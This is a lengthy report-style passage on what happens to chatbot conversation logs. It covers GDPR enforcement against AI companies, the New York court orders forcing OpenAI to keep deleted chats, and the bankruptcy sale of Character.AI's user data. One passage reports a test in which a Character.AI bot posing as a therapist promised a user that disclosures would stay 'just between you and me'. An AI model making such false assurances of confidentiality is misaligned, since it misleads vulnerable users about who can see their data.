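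*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) sums up Europe's record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". In 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a task force. By March 2026, only Italy had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, and the Court of Rome had just annulled it. According to the article, a representative of another authority said shortly after the Italian fine that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it still had not appeared.

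The claim holds for the launch of ChatGPT but not for chatbots in general. In 2025 the Garante fined the US company Luka €5 million over Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. It found that in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for using people's data and had no age checks. Luka appealed. On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the US company behind Character.AI, €158,000. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* lists the provisions the company broke, including the duty to appoint an EU representative, which applies only to companies with no EU office. According to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*, the company must also improve its age checks and make minors' accounts private by default.

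The Garante acted alone in both cases. Neither fine was for refusing to erase a conversation, though both companies hold very intimate ones.

In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court also annulled a larger fine, Amazon's €746 million, because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court still largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. PPC Land reports that European regulators have announced €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, and that courts have annulled or companies are contesting nearly 40% of that total.

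Ireland accounts for more than half of the €7.1 billion. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, including €530.77 million in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). About €530 million of the 2025 total came from one fine against TikTok over transfers of data to China. Noyb has calculated that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines on large technology companies. That figure makes the DPC look weaker than it is, because Irish authorities cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending, and the fine may still be upheld.

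### Supervision without fines

The Cross-Border Data Forum also gives a counterargument. OpenAI introduced its opt-out from training, its privacy notice and its age checks within weeks of the Italian ban in 2023 because a regulator had shut it out of a market. This was long before the regulator imposed the fine that was later annulled. A user in Munich who turns off training today is using the opt-out introduced then.

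The DPC has obtained changes in a similar way. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object, which the Cologne court counted in its favour. X made its promise about Grok only after the DPC went to court in August 2024.

Most of this work never reaches a court. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reported in September that between 2021 and 2025 it had engaged with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek on about 180 AI products and services. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, DPC deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May 2026 that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies, and that 79% of this concerned generative AI.

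The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), explains that this supervision is voluntary and separate from complaints and formal inquiries. Companies show the DPC their plans and risk assessments before launch, and its staff suggest changes. Most engagements ended in recommendations. According to the DPC, companies improved their legal bases, notices and protection of children, and collected less data.

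Early intervention has a clear advantage for users: if a regulator stops a company from training on a set of chats, nobody has to work out later how to remove them from a model. A fine imposed three years after training comes too late to prevent that problem. But the evidence of improvement comes from the DPC itself, which has an interest in presenting its method as a success. Early intervention also gives users little to rely on, because a recommendation creates no precedent, and a user who complains about a retention period may never learn that the DPC had discussed it with the company. The report has chapters on transparency, legal bases, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasure or retention.

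#### The DPC's statement of 4 December 2026

The latest intervention by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) concerns AI agents, which can connect to a person's email and messages and act on their behalf. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private messages through such agents. They dropped the plans after talks with the DPC. The DPC called training on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it did not comply with the GDPR.

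If someone connects an agent to their inbox, it can read a friend's email about a diagnosis, and the friend has no way of knowing. The companies have now promised not to train on such emails, which most benefits people who never chose to use an agent. Some have also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission is still negotiating with others.

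The DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so users cannot check whether their own provider made one. It restricted its statement to training, and did not limit how long a company may keep messages that an agent has read, explain how the friend could have them erased, or mention messages that companies had already collected. It left ordinary chatbot conversations to the existing opt-outs, which it encouraged people to use. A question about a rash typed into a chatbot therefore gets less protection than the same question emailed to a doctor, except where the rules on health data cover both.

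### European complaints about chatbots

Several people have asked regulators to make a chatbot company correct or erase what its model produces about them. The privacy group noyb brought the best-documented cases, including one about its founder, Max Schrems.

| Complaint | Filed | What the complainant wants | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukasz Olejnik, Poland, against OpenAI | 2023 | Correction of false biographical details | No published decision by March 2026 |
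| noyb, Austria, against OpenAI | April 2024 | Correction or erasure of a wrong birth date; a full answer to an access request | In Ireland; pending in autumn 2026 |
| noyb, Norway, against OpenAI | March 2025 | Deletion of a false murder accusation | In Ireland; pending in November 2026 |
| noyb, eleven countries, against Meta | June 2024 | An end to training on users' posts | Six lost, five pending |
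| noyb, eight countries, against X | August 2024 | An end to training on users' posts | All pending |

ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birth date for Schrems, and OpenAI refused to correct or erase it, saying this was impossible, according to The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for 'uncorrectable errors'* (2024). According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop shop, and the authority tried to broker a settlement. In June 2024 OpenAI answered the access request, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, nearly nine months after noyb filed it, according to the log. It was still pending about two and a half years after filing, according to noyb's table of its cases, *Artificial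 Intelligence*.

In the Norwegian case, ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and adjust the model to stop producing such errors. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb argues that a small notice saying the chatbot can make mistakes is not enough. The case moved to Ireland within about three months. If the DPC ever decides the case, it will have to address whether OpenAI can satisfy Article 17 by blocking an answer or has to change the model.

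None of these complaints is about a stored chat log. A complaint about a log should be simpler, because OpenAI can find the chat through the user's account and delete it. It may also end quickly, because Irish law lets the DPC close a complaint by "amicable resolution" if the complainant agrees. That suits someone who only wants the chat gone, though it produces no ruling that others can use. Some people feel pushed into it. The campaign group Ekō (2026) reports that in April 2026 the DPC asked a Norwegian who had complained about Meta in 2024 to consider settling, but the Norwegian refused.

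The DPC's backlog is also growing. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. It finished 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 43% more than in 2024, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Contacts in early 2026 were 60% above their 2024 level, and regulators attribute much of the rise to people drafting complaints with chatbots, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). The DPC cannot turn people away just for complaining often, because the Court of Justice held in 2025 that an authority may not reject complaints as excessive on their number alone. That case concerned a man who had made 77 complaints in about 20 months.

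Slow enforcement gives companies less reason to answer requests properly. Noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers every access request that the group sent in eight years. Of these requests, 16.5% got a reply that noyb judged satisfactory, 53.7% got an incomplete one, and almost 30% got none. Noyb tends to write to companies that it already suspects, so these figures are worse than an average user should expect.

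### The FTC's inquiries into chatbot companies

In July 2023, the same year the Garante began investigating OpenAI, the FTC sent the company a formal demand for documents. It asked whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices, or had harmed people's reputations. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) reports that the FTC also asked how OpenAI developed and trained its models. The FTC asked about the March 2023 fault that had exposed conversation titles as well. The two regulators were looking at much the same conduct. The Garante took ten days to act and issued a fine that did not last. As far as is publicly known, the FTC has neither charged OpenAI nor closed the investigation.

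In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. The agency focused mainly on the effects on children, but also asked how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. It used a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, though it could still use what it learns to open a case. It had published no findings by December 2026.

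The FTC has not yet used its strongest remedy, an order to delete models built on improperly used data, against a large chatbot company. A US user who reports a broken deletion promise would therefore be asking the agency to do something new, and would have no right to a reply.

### State investigations and fines

State attorneys general have become more active than the FTC on chatbots. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 of them sent OpenAI a subpoena covering, among other things, its advertising, data practices and treatment of minors, according to Tom's Hardware. The subpoena sought information and did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing. OpenAI told reporters that it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida had sued the company earlier that month, accusing it of spurring young people to crime and violence. Law360's *Fla.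 AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants outside safeguards on model development and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors. Neither measure would give adults more control over their stored chats. Several states have also investigated Character.AI and found potential privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

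Fines under state privacy laws show what regulators look for when they do reach a conclusion. California has brought the best-known cases:

| Company | Date | Amount | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | Demanded too much information from people opting out of the sale of their data |
| Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer | May 2025 | $345,178 | Opt-out tool did not work for 40 days |
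| Healthline, a health website | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Shared readers' data with advertisers after they had opted out |
| Tractor Supply, a farm retailer | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Opt-out did not stop all sharing of data |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Did not apply opt-outs across all of a user's devices and services |

None of these five cases involved a chatbot or a refusal to delete. Regulators can test an opt-out from outside by switching it on and checking whether the website still sends data to advertisers, but they would have to inspect a company's servers or find a witness to prove that it kept a deleted chat.

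One person's complaint can still start a case in California. CalPrivacy began its investigation of Tractor Supply after a Placerville resident complained.

The Healthline case is the most useful to someone who has told a chatbot about an illness. The site had sent advertisers the titles of articles that people read, including some that suggested the reader had a particular diagnosis. California's attorney general argued that this broke the CCPA's limit on the purposes for which companies may use data, because readers would not expect this sharing, even though the company had a privacy policy. The same limit governs how long a company may keep data. The attorney general could therefore argue that someone who asks a chatbot about Crohn's disease does not expect the company to store the question for five years.

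## Court orders that require deleted chats to be kept

Although regulators can make a company delete chats, a judge can order it to keep them for a lawsuit that doesn't involve the users. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, because newspapers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule for more than four months for most users, in Europe as well as in the US.

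### The duty to preserve evidence

In the US, anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit must stop destroying documents that may be relevant to it. The best-known statement of this duty is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a sex discrimination case in which the bank's staff had deleted relevant emails. The judge held that such a party must suspend its routine deletion and set up a "litigation hold" to preserve relevant documents. This duty applies without a court order, but the other side can ask the judge for a preservation order if it thinks a company is still destroying evidence. The order specifies what the company must keep and overrides its normal deletion schedule.

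The duty to preserve evidence is broad because American pretrial discovery is broad. In discovery, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Under the federal rules, a party can get anything relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, like advice from a lawyer. Lawyers send demands directly to the other side and go to the judge only if it refuses.

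A company can face penalties if it loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. If it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the evidence was bad for the company. Under US law, a chatbot company that is being sued therefore usually risks much more by deleting a chat too early than by keeping it too long.

### The order of 13 May 2025

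The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later sued too. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles for users. Chat logs are the most direct evidence for the second claim. OpenAI says it told the Times's lawyers in February 2024 that it would keep deleting chats under its privacy policies, and that they did not object until that December.

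Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pretrial disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But at a hearing in January 2025 she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. She imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete all their chats.

The publishers renewed their request in May, and this time Judge Wang granted it. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order applied whether a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. It made no exception for Europe, although OpenAI had warned her in January about privacy laws around the world. Californians could not rely on their deletion right either,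 because the CCPA lets companies keep data to comply with a legal obligation.

The order covered deleted and temporary chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most of what business customers sent through OpenAI's API. It didn't affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Wang tried to reassure users at a hearing on 27 May by saying the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

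#### OpenAI's objections and the district judge's answer

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May but left open whether the deleted chats were relevant enough to justify the burden of keeping them. On 3 June the company took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case.

OpenAI (2025) argued that the order served no purpose because the company already had tens of billions of chats that the publishers could sample. It said the publishers had no evidence that people who read news articles through ChatGPT were more likely to delete their chats. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts had extracted article text only with strange prompts, such as one threatening to kill a kitten unless the model completed an article. OpenAI also said that compliance would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users.

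OpenAI's best argument was for excluding API logs from the order. Under its standard policy, every API log expires after 30 days, so business customers can't delete individual logs. Nobody could therefore have selectively deleted logs to hide infringement, which was the concern behind the order. Wang had still kept the API logs in the order.

Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. A district judge overturns a magistrate judge's procedural order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) reports that Stein thought OpenAI had not met that high standard. He also thought its challenge might be premature, since the two sides were still working on a solution. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference"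 that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Stein also relied on OpenAI's user agreement. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he suggested the agreement already let OpenAI keep data as part of a legal process, and that this was what was happening. This fairly answers the claim that the order broke OpenAI's promises, since OpenAI had always made an exception for legal obligations. It doesn't answer the objection that the order was too broad, because a company's agreement to obey court orders doesn't settle how far an order should go.

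#### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The publishers had good reasons to want the logs. OpenAI had publicly called ChatGPT's reproduction of articles "a rare bug". The publishers' own prompts could show what ChatGPT was able to reproduce, but only the logs could show what it had reproduced for real users. If people who used ChatGPT to avoid paying for news were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the problem. The publishers also argue that OpenAI should have started preserving logs when the Times sued. OpenAI kept deleting them for more than a year after that.

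The weak point in the case for keeping deleted chats is the link between deletion and infringement. People delete chats about illness, money and relationships for reasons unrelated to the newspapers' claims. The digital rights group EFF complained that the court had, without evidence, treated people who delete their data as probable infringers. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of all ChatGPT conversations contained material relevant to their claims.

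The court could have tested the theory with a smaller order. At the higher estimate, a random sample of ten million deleted chats would contain about 600 relevant ones, enough to show whether deleted chats differ much from the rest. On 29 May Wang told the two sides to start sampling the deleted chats, but kept the full order in force in the meantime.

### Users who tried to intervene

Two users asked to join the case. The first was Jason Bramble, the president of a small software consultancy in Florida that used ChatGPT to draft patent applications and source code for clients. In *Motion to Intervene by Jason Bramble, President of Spark Innovations Corp*, Bramble (2025) asked Wang to exclude the data of people and firms outside the case or, failing that, to have OpenAI notify them and let them opt out. Wang refused ten days later because a company can't appear in federal court without a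 lawyer.

Aidan Hunt, an individual user without a lawyer, filed a two-page motion on 6 June. Hunt claimed a constitutional right to privacy and a contractual right to have chats deleted on schedule, and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected the motion on 20 June for several reasons:

- Hunt had not attached a pleading setting out a legal claim.
- The motion was late, because the publishers had raised the deletions in court filings in January and February.
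- The case was about copyright, and users' privacy was a "collateral" issue that would delay it.
- The order did not give anyone's chats to the publishers, so any harm to Hunt depended on later events.
- Nothing suggested that OpenAI couldn't argue the point by itself.

The finding that Hunt acted too late is harsh. Hunt acted 24 days after the 13 May order, which was the first to affect any user, and few users follow the filings in a copyright case. Hunt also predicted that the court would later order OpenAI to disclose chats, which Wang dismissed as unsupported. Less than five months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, though these did not include deleted ones.

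A better-prepared motion might have had more success, since courts do sometimes let outsiders intervene to protect a privilege, such as the confidentiality of legal advice. But American procedure gives users no regular way to take part in such a dispute. It treats chat logs as the company's documents. Only a party, or anyone a party demands evidence from, can ask for a protective order limiting discovery, and the publishers demanded the chats from OpenAI. The court gave users no individual notice and no chance to object.

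That left OpenAI to speak for the users. Their interests overlapped, because keeping fewer chats also meant keeping less evidence against the company. But OpenAI could settle the dispute over keeping chats whenever a deal suited it. It did so in October 2025, on terms that lifted the requirement for some users' chats but not others'.

### The end of the general duty and the European exclusion

On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between OpenAI and the publishers that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The agreement gives no date on which OpenAI may delete the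 rest. OpenAI describes them as data from April to September 2025, presumably because chats deleted in mid-April were still on its servers when the preservation order was issued.

The European exclusion does not cover accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers listed, mostly belonging to obscure news sites. OpenAI must preserve logs from these accounts "irrespective of originating location". Two of the domains end in .es, the suffix for Spain.

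The agreement releases European chats from a store of data "already preserved and segregated", so OpenAI must have been keeping them since the order took effect in May. On its help page, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the publishers' demand. After the agreement, OpenAI announced that it no longer had to keep European chats, but gave no date for deleting them.

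Suppose the three users in Munich, Los Angeles and Atlanta had deleted their chats about Crohn's disease on 20 May 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased them by 19 June, but instead it would have kept all three over the summer. The agreement would then have let OpenAI delete the Munich chat, but it would still have to keep the other two, including the colleague's name in each.

The exclusion depends on where the user was when they sent the chat. It covers chats an American student sends from Munich but not those a German sends while on holiday in Florida, even though OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the German's account and the GDPR still applies.

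### The 20 million conversations

In a separate dispute, the publishers asked for their lawyers to be able to read chats that users had not deleted, which is more intrusive than having OpenAI keep them. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted that offer after asking the court for 120 million. Anderson Kill, a law firm, reports that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats.

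In October the two sides disagreed over what the publishers would receive. OpenAI wanted to search the sample for the publishers' text and hand over only the matches, which the publishers estimated would be between 200 and 1,200 chats. The publishers wanted all 20 million. Wang ruled for the publishers in November, and again in December after OpenAI asked her to reconsider. She reasoned that chats without news content were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on them. OpenAI argues that its copying was fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission, and it points to the many harmless things people do with ChatGPT.

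#### What de-identification left in

OpenAI first removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. In its December 2025 objection, OpenAI said that this process was not designed to remove private information that did not identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. Removing the author's name from a chat about Crohn's disease would therefore leave the symptoms in. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had successfully refused to hand over its own staff's logs from an internal tool, partly because they contained journalists' confidential material.

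OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the federal appeals court in New York stopped a judge from ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls before anyone had identified the relevant ones. On 5 January 2026 Stein ruled against OpenAI again. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that he considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards he accepted as sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification, and an order restricting what the lawyers may do with the material.

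Stein's distinction between wiretapped conversations and chats that users voluntarily share with OpenAI is easy to accept for wiretaps, but it applies very broadly, because everyone who uses an online service voluntarily discloses something to it. On that reasoning, a user's privacy will always count for less in discovery than OpenAI's users probably assume. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) also complained that no one had asked the people concerned.

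Court orders have affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge in California ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of five million prompts and answers. According to OpenAI, Anthropic had offered that sample itself.

#### The dispute in 2026

Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that the publishers also wanted OpenAI to retrieve millions of deleted chats and face sanctions. On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, so they may contain more copied articles than later ones. Wang left the details of de-identification to the two sides. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more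 ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, report that the two sides were to discuss privacy at a confidential settlement conference.

On 9 July the publishers filed a motion for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of chats, continuing to delete some after the May 2025 order, and redacting the 20 million sampled chats so heavily that they became "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, systematic copying of their articles. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search its data for two years (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI had earlier denied deleting any data in response to the lawsuit.

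The accusation also matters to users. If OpenAI could search its logs all along, it could have found the relevant chats in 2024, and the publishers would have had less reason to demand everyone else's. As far as is publicly known, the court has not ruled on the motion. In November 2026 the publishers were also still waiting for a decision on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

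### Whether an EU court could have made the same order

The GDPR also makes an exception for lawsuits. Under Article 17(3)(e), the right to erasure does not apply to data that a company needs "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". A parallel exception in Article 9 covers sensitive data, so a company can keep even a chat about an illness if it needs the chat as evidence. But both exceptions cover only what is necessary, so the company must be able to explain why it needs those particular chats.

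OpenAI could have relied on Article 17(3)(e) to keep the European chats it held in 2025, because the provision is not limited to claims in European courts. In 2018 the EDPB accepted that a similar exception, for sending data abroad, can apply to American discovery if the company first considers whether anonymised or pseudonymised data would be enough. But OpenAI had argued to Stein that the deleted chats were useless to the case, which would have made the exception harder to claim. It could have replied that it still needed to keep them because a US judge could punish it for deleting them. No European court has decided whether that kind of necessity counts under Article 17(3)(e).

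Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, though a company may still comply if the regulation gives it another ground for sending the data. This didn't block Wang's order, because she required OpenAI to keep chats, not to disclose them. Article 48 would apply more directly to the 20 million logs if the sample contains any that Europeans wrote. OpenAI's two objections to Stein relied on US law and did not raise the article.

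European law probably would not have stopped an American judge from ordering a company to keep deleted chats. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts can order the companies before them to produce evidence from abroad without using the Hague Evidence Convention, the treaty under which courts gather evidence for one another. A foreign law forbidding disclosure does not remove that power. European law instead had its effect through the October 2025 agreement. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, attributes the European exclusion to privacy compliance.

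Courts in the EU can also order evidence to be preserved in copyright cases. A 2004 directive on intellectual property requires member states to give courts this power, even before a lawsuit begins, if the rights holder has presented reasonable evidence of infringement. The measures must be proportionate. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish dispute over a bill for building work, the EU's Court of Justice added that a judge deciding whether to order a company to produce personal data must weigh the interests of the people it describes and consider less intrusive options, such as pseudonymising the records.

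A court in Munich could therefore have ordered OpenAI to keep every chat that contained a publisher's text, or a random sample of deleted chats. But a guess about why people delete chats would hardly have justified keeping every deleted one.

This restraint can make it harder for European rights holders to gather evidence. The German music rights society GEMA won its Munich case against OpenAI over song lyrics without needing any users' chats. But without American discovery, a German newspaper would find it much harder to establish how often ChatGPT had given its articles to real readers.

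Users would not normally be parties to the German case either. The difference is that a user in Munich can separately sue OpenAI or complain to a data protection authority about the chats it has kept. A complaint would not have been resolved in time to matter in 2025, because the New York order lasted four and a half months and Ireland's regulator has taken years over complaints about ChatGPT.

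## What happens to chats when the company is sold or goes bankrupt

Whoever buys a chatbot company usually gets its chat logs too. Most privacy policies allow the company to transfer users' data if the business is sold. When a solvent US company is sold, no judge has to review what happens to the data, so users depend on state law and on the FTC's view that a buyer must keep the seller's privacy promises.

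The FTC set out that view in 2014, when Facebook bought WhatsApp, a messaging service that had promised not to use people's data for advertising. An FTC official wrote to both companies that they had to keep the promise unless users agreed to a change. In 2016 WhatsApp began sharing phone numbers with Facebook and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having the numbers used for advertising. The FTC took no publicly known action. About a month after WhatsApp announced the change, Hamburg's data protection authority forbade Facebook to use the data of Germany's 35 million WhatsApp users because the users had not validly consented. German courts upheld the ban.

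### When a bankrupt company may sell customer data

Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can sell almost anything it owns if the judge approves. In 2005 Congress added a rule on customer data to section 363(b)(1):

1. The rule applies only if the company had told customers that it would not transfer their identifying details to outsiders, and only if that policy was in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing.
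2. If the rule applies, the company can still sell the details in a way that is consistent with the policy.
3. If the sale would break the policy, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who supervises bankruptcies, must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. After a hearing, the judge can approve the sale unless someone shows that it would violate another law.

A bankruptcy judge can approve the sale of users' chats even if the company promised never to sell them. The promise only makes the judge examine the sale more closely, and the company can avoid that by changing its privacy policy before it files for bankruptcy.

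Under Section 332, the ombudsman advises the judge on the privacy policy, what customers stand to lose and less harmful alternatives, but has no veto. The bankrupt company pays for this work, which leaves less money for its creditors.

The rule may not cover everything in a chat log. It protects names, contact details and payment card numbers that people gave the company to obtain something for personal use. It covers other information only if disclosing it would lead to someone identifying or contacting the person. For example, it may not cover a description of Crohn's disease stored under a username.

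### Toysmart and 23andMe

Congress wrote the rule in response to the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised never to share customers' details with third parties. In 2000 it went out of business and advertised for sale a customer list that included children's names and birth dates. The FTC sued, then agreed to let Toysmart sell the list to a buyer in a related business that took over the whole website, followed the old policy and asked customers before changing it. Many state attorneys general thought these terms were too lenient. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

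The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with about 15 million customers. Its privacy statement had long disclosed that the company might transfer personal data in a sale, according to *Chrome Holding Co*, a summary of the case under 23andMe's later name. TTAM, a non-profit founded by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding at $305 million. Texas, California and a group of 29 other states and Washington, DC, went to court to demand customers' explicit consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe's Proposed Bankruptcy Sale Prompts States' Challenge* (2025). The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, also recommended asking customers to opt in.

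The judge approved the sale in June 2025 without that condition. He held that section 363(b)(1) does not broadly override state law, but he found no state law that blocked this sale. 23andMe first moved the data to a new subsidiary, which TTAM then bought. This helped because some states restrict passing genetic data to a third party, and the data stayed in one company while its owner changed. TTAM also agreed to keep the old privacy policy and strengthen it. According to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025), 17 states and Washington, DC, accepted the deal partly because they did not consider a buyer run by 23andMe's founder a true third party. Customers could still delete their data, and about 1.9 million had asked to do so by June 2025.

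### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its service, Character.AI, lets people chat with invented characters, including some that pose as therapists. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, a lack of profit and investors' fear of lawsuits, and told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without users' data or chats, so the company needed another buyer for everything else.

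Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, DC, filed a notice with the court calling for children and consumers to be protected in any sale (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The notice cited a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The states set nine conditions for any buyer. According to Rijo (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026), the form of contract the company offered bidders in November contained none of them.

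On 27 October the US Trustee asked for an ombudsman. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted to know what earlier versions had disclosed about a sale and how the company had told users about the changes. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (anoni.net, 2026). He also indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules, which he approved on 4 November.

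On 14 November, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as its opening bidder. The LLC offered $10 million for the app, the AI models, the brand, and users' accounts and chats. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the package included advertising data and records of people's consents, opt-outs and age checks.

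By 18 November the judge had ordered that an ombudsman be appointed after all. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department, attributes this to pressure from the states. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, she and the Trustee first objected to the bidder, but withdrew their objections once the company disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. The judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November.

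The states, now numbering 41 plus Washington, DC, had filed a new objection on 20 November. They said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats came with IP addresses and, for users the company had flagged, risk scores. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists or doctors. The states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing FTC orders that had made companies destroy models.

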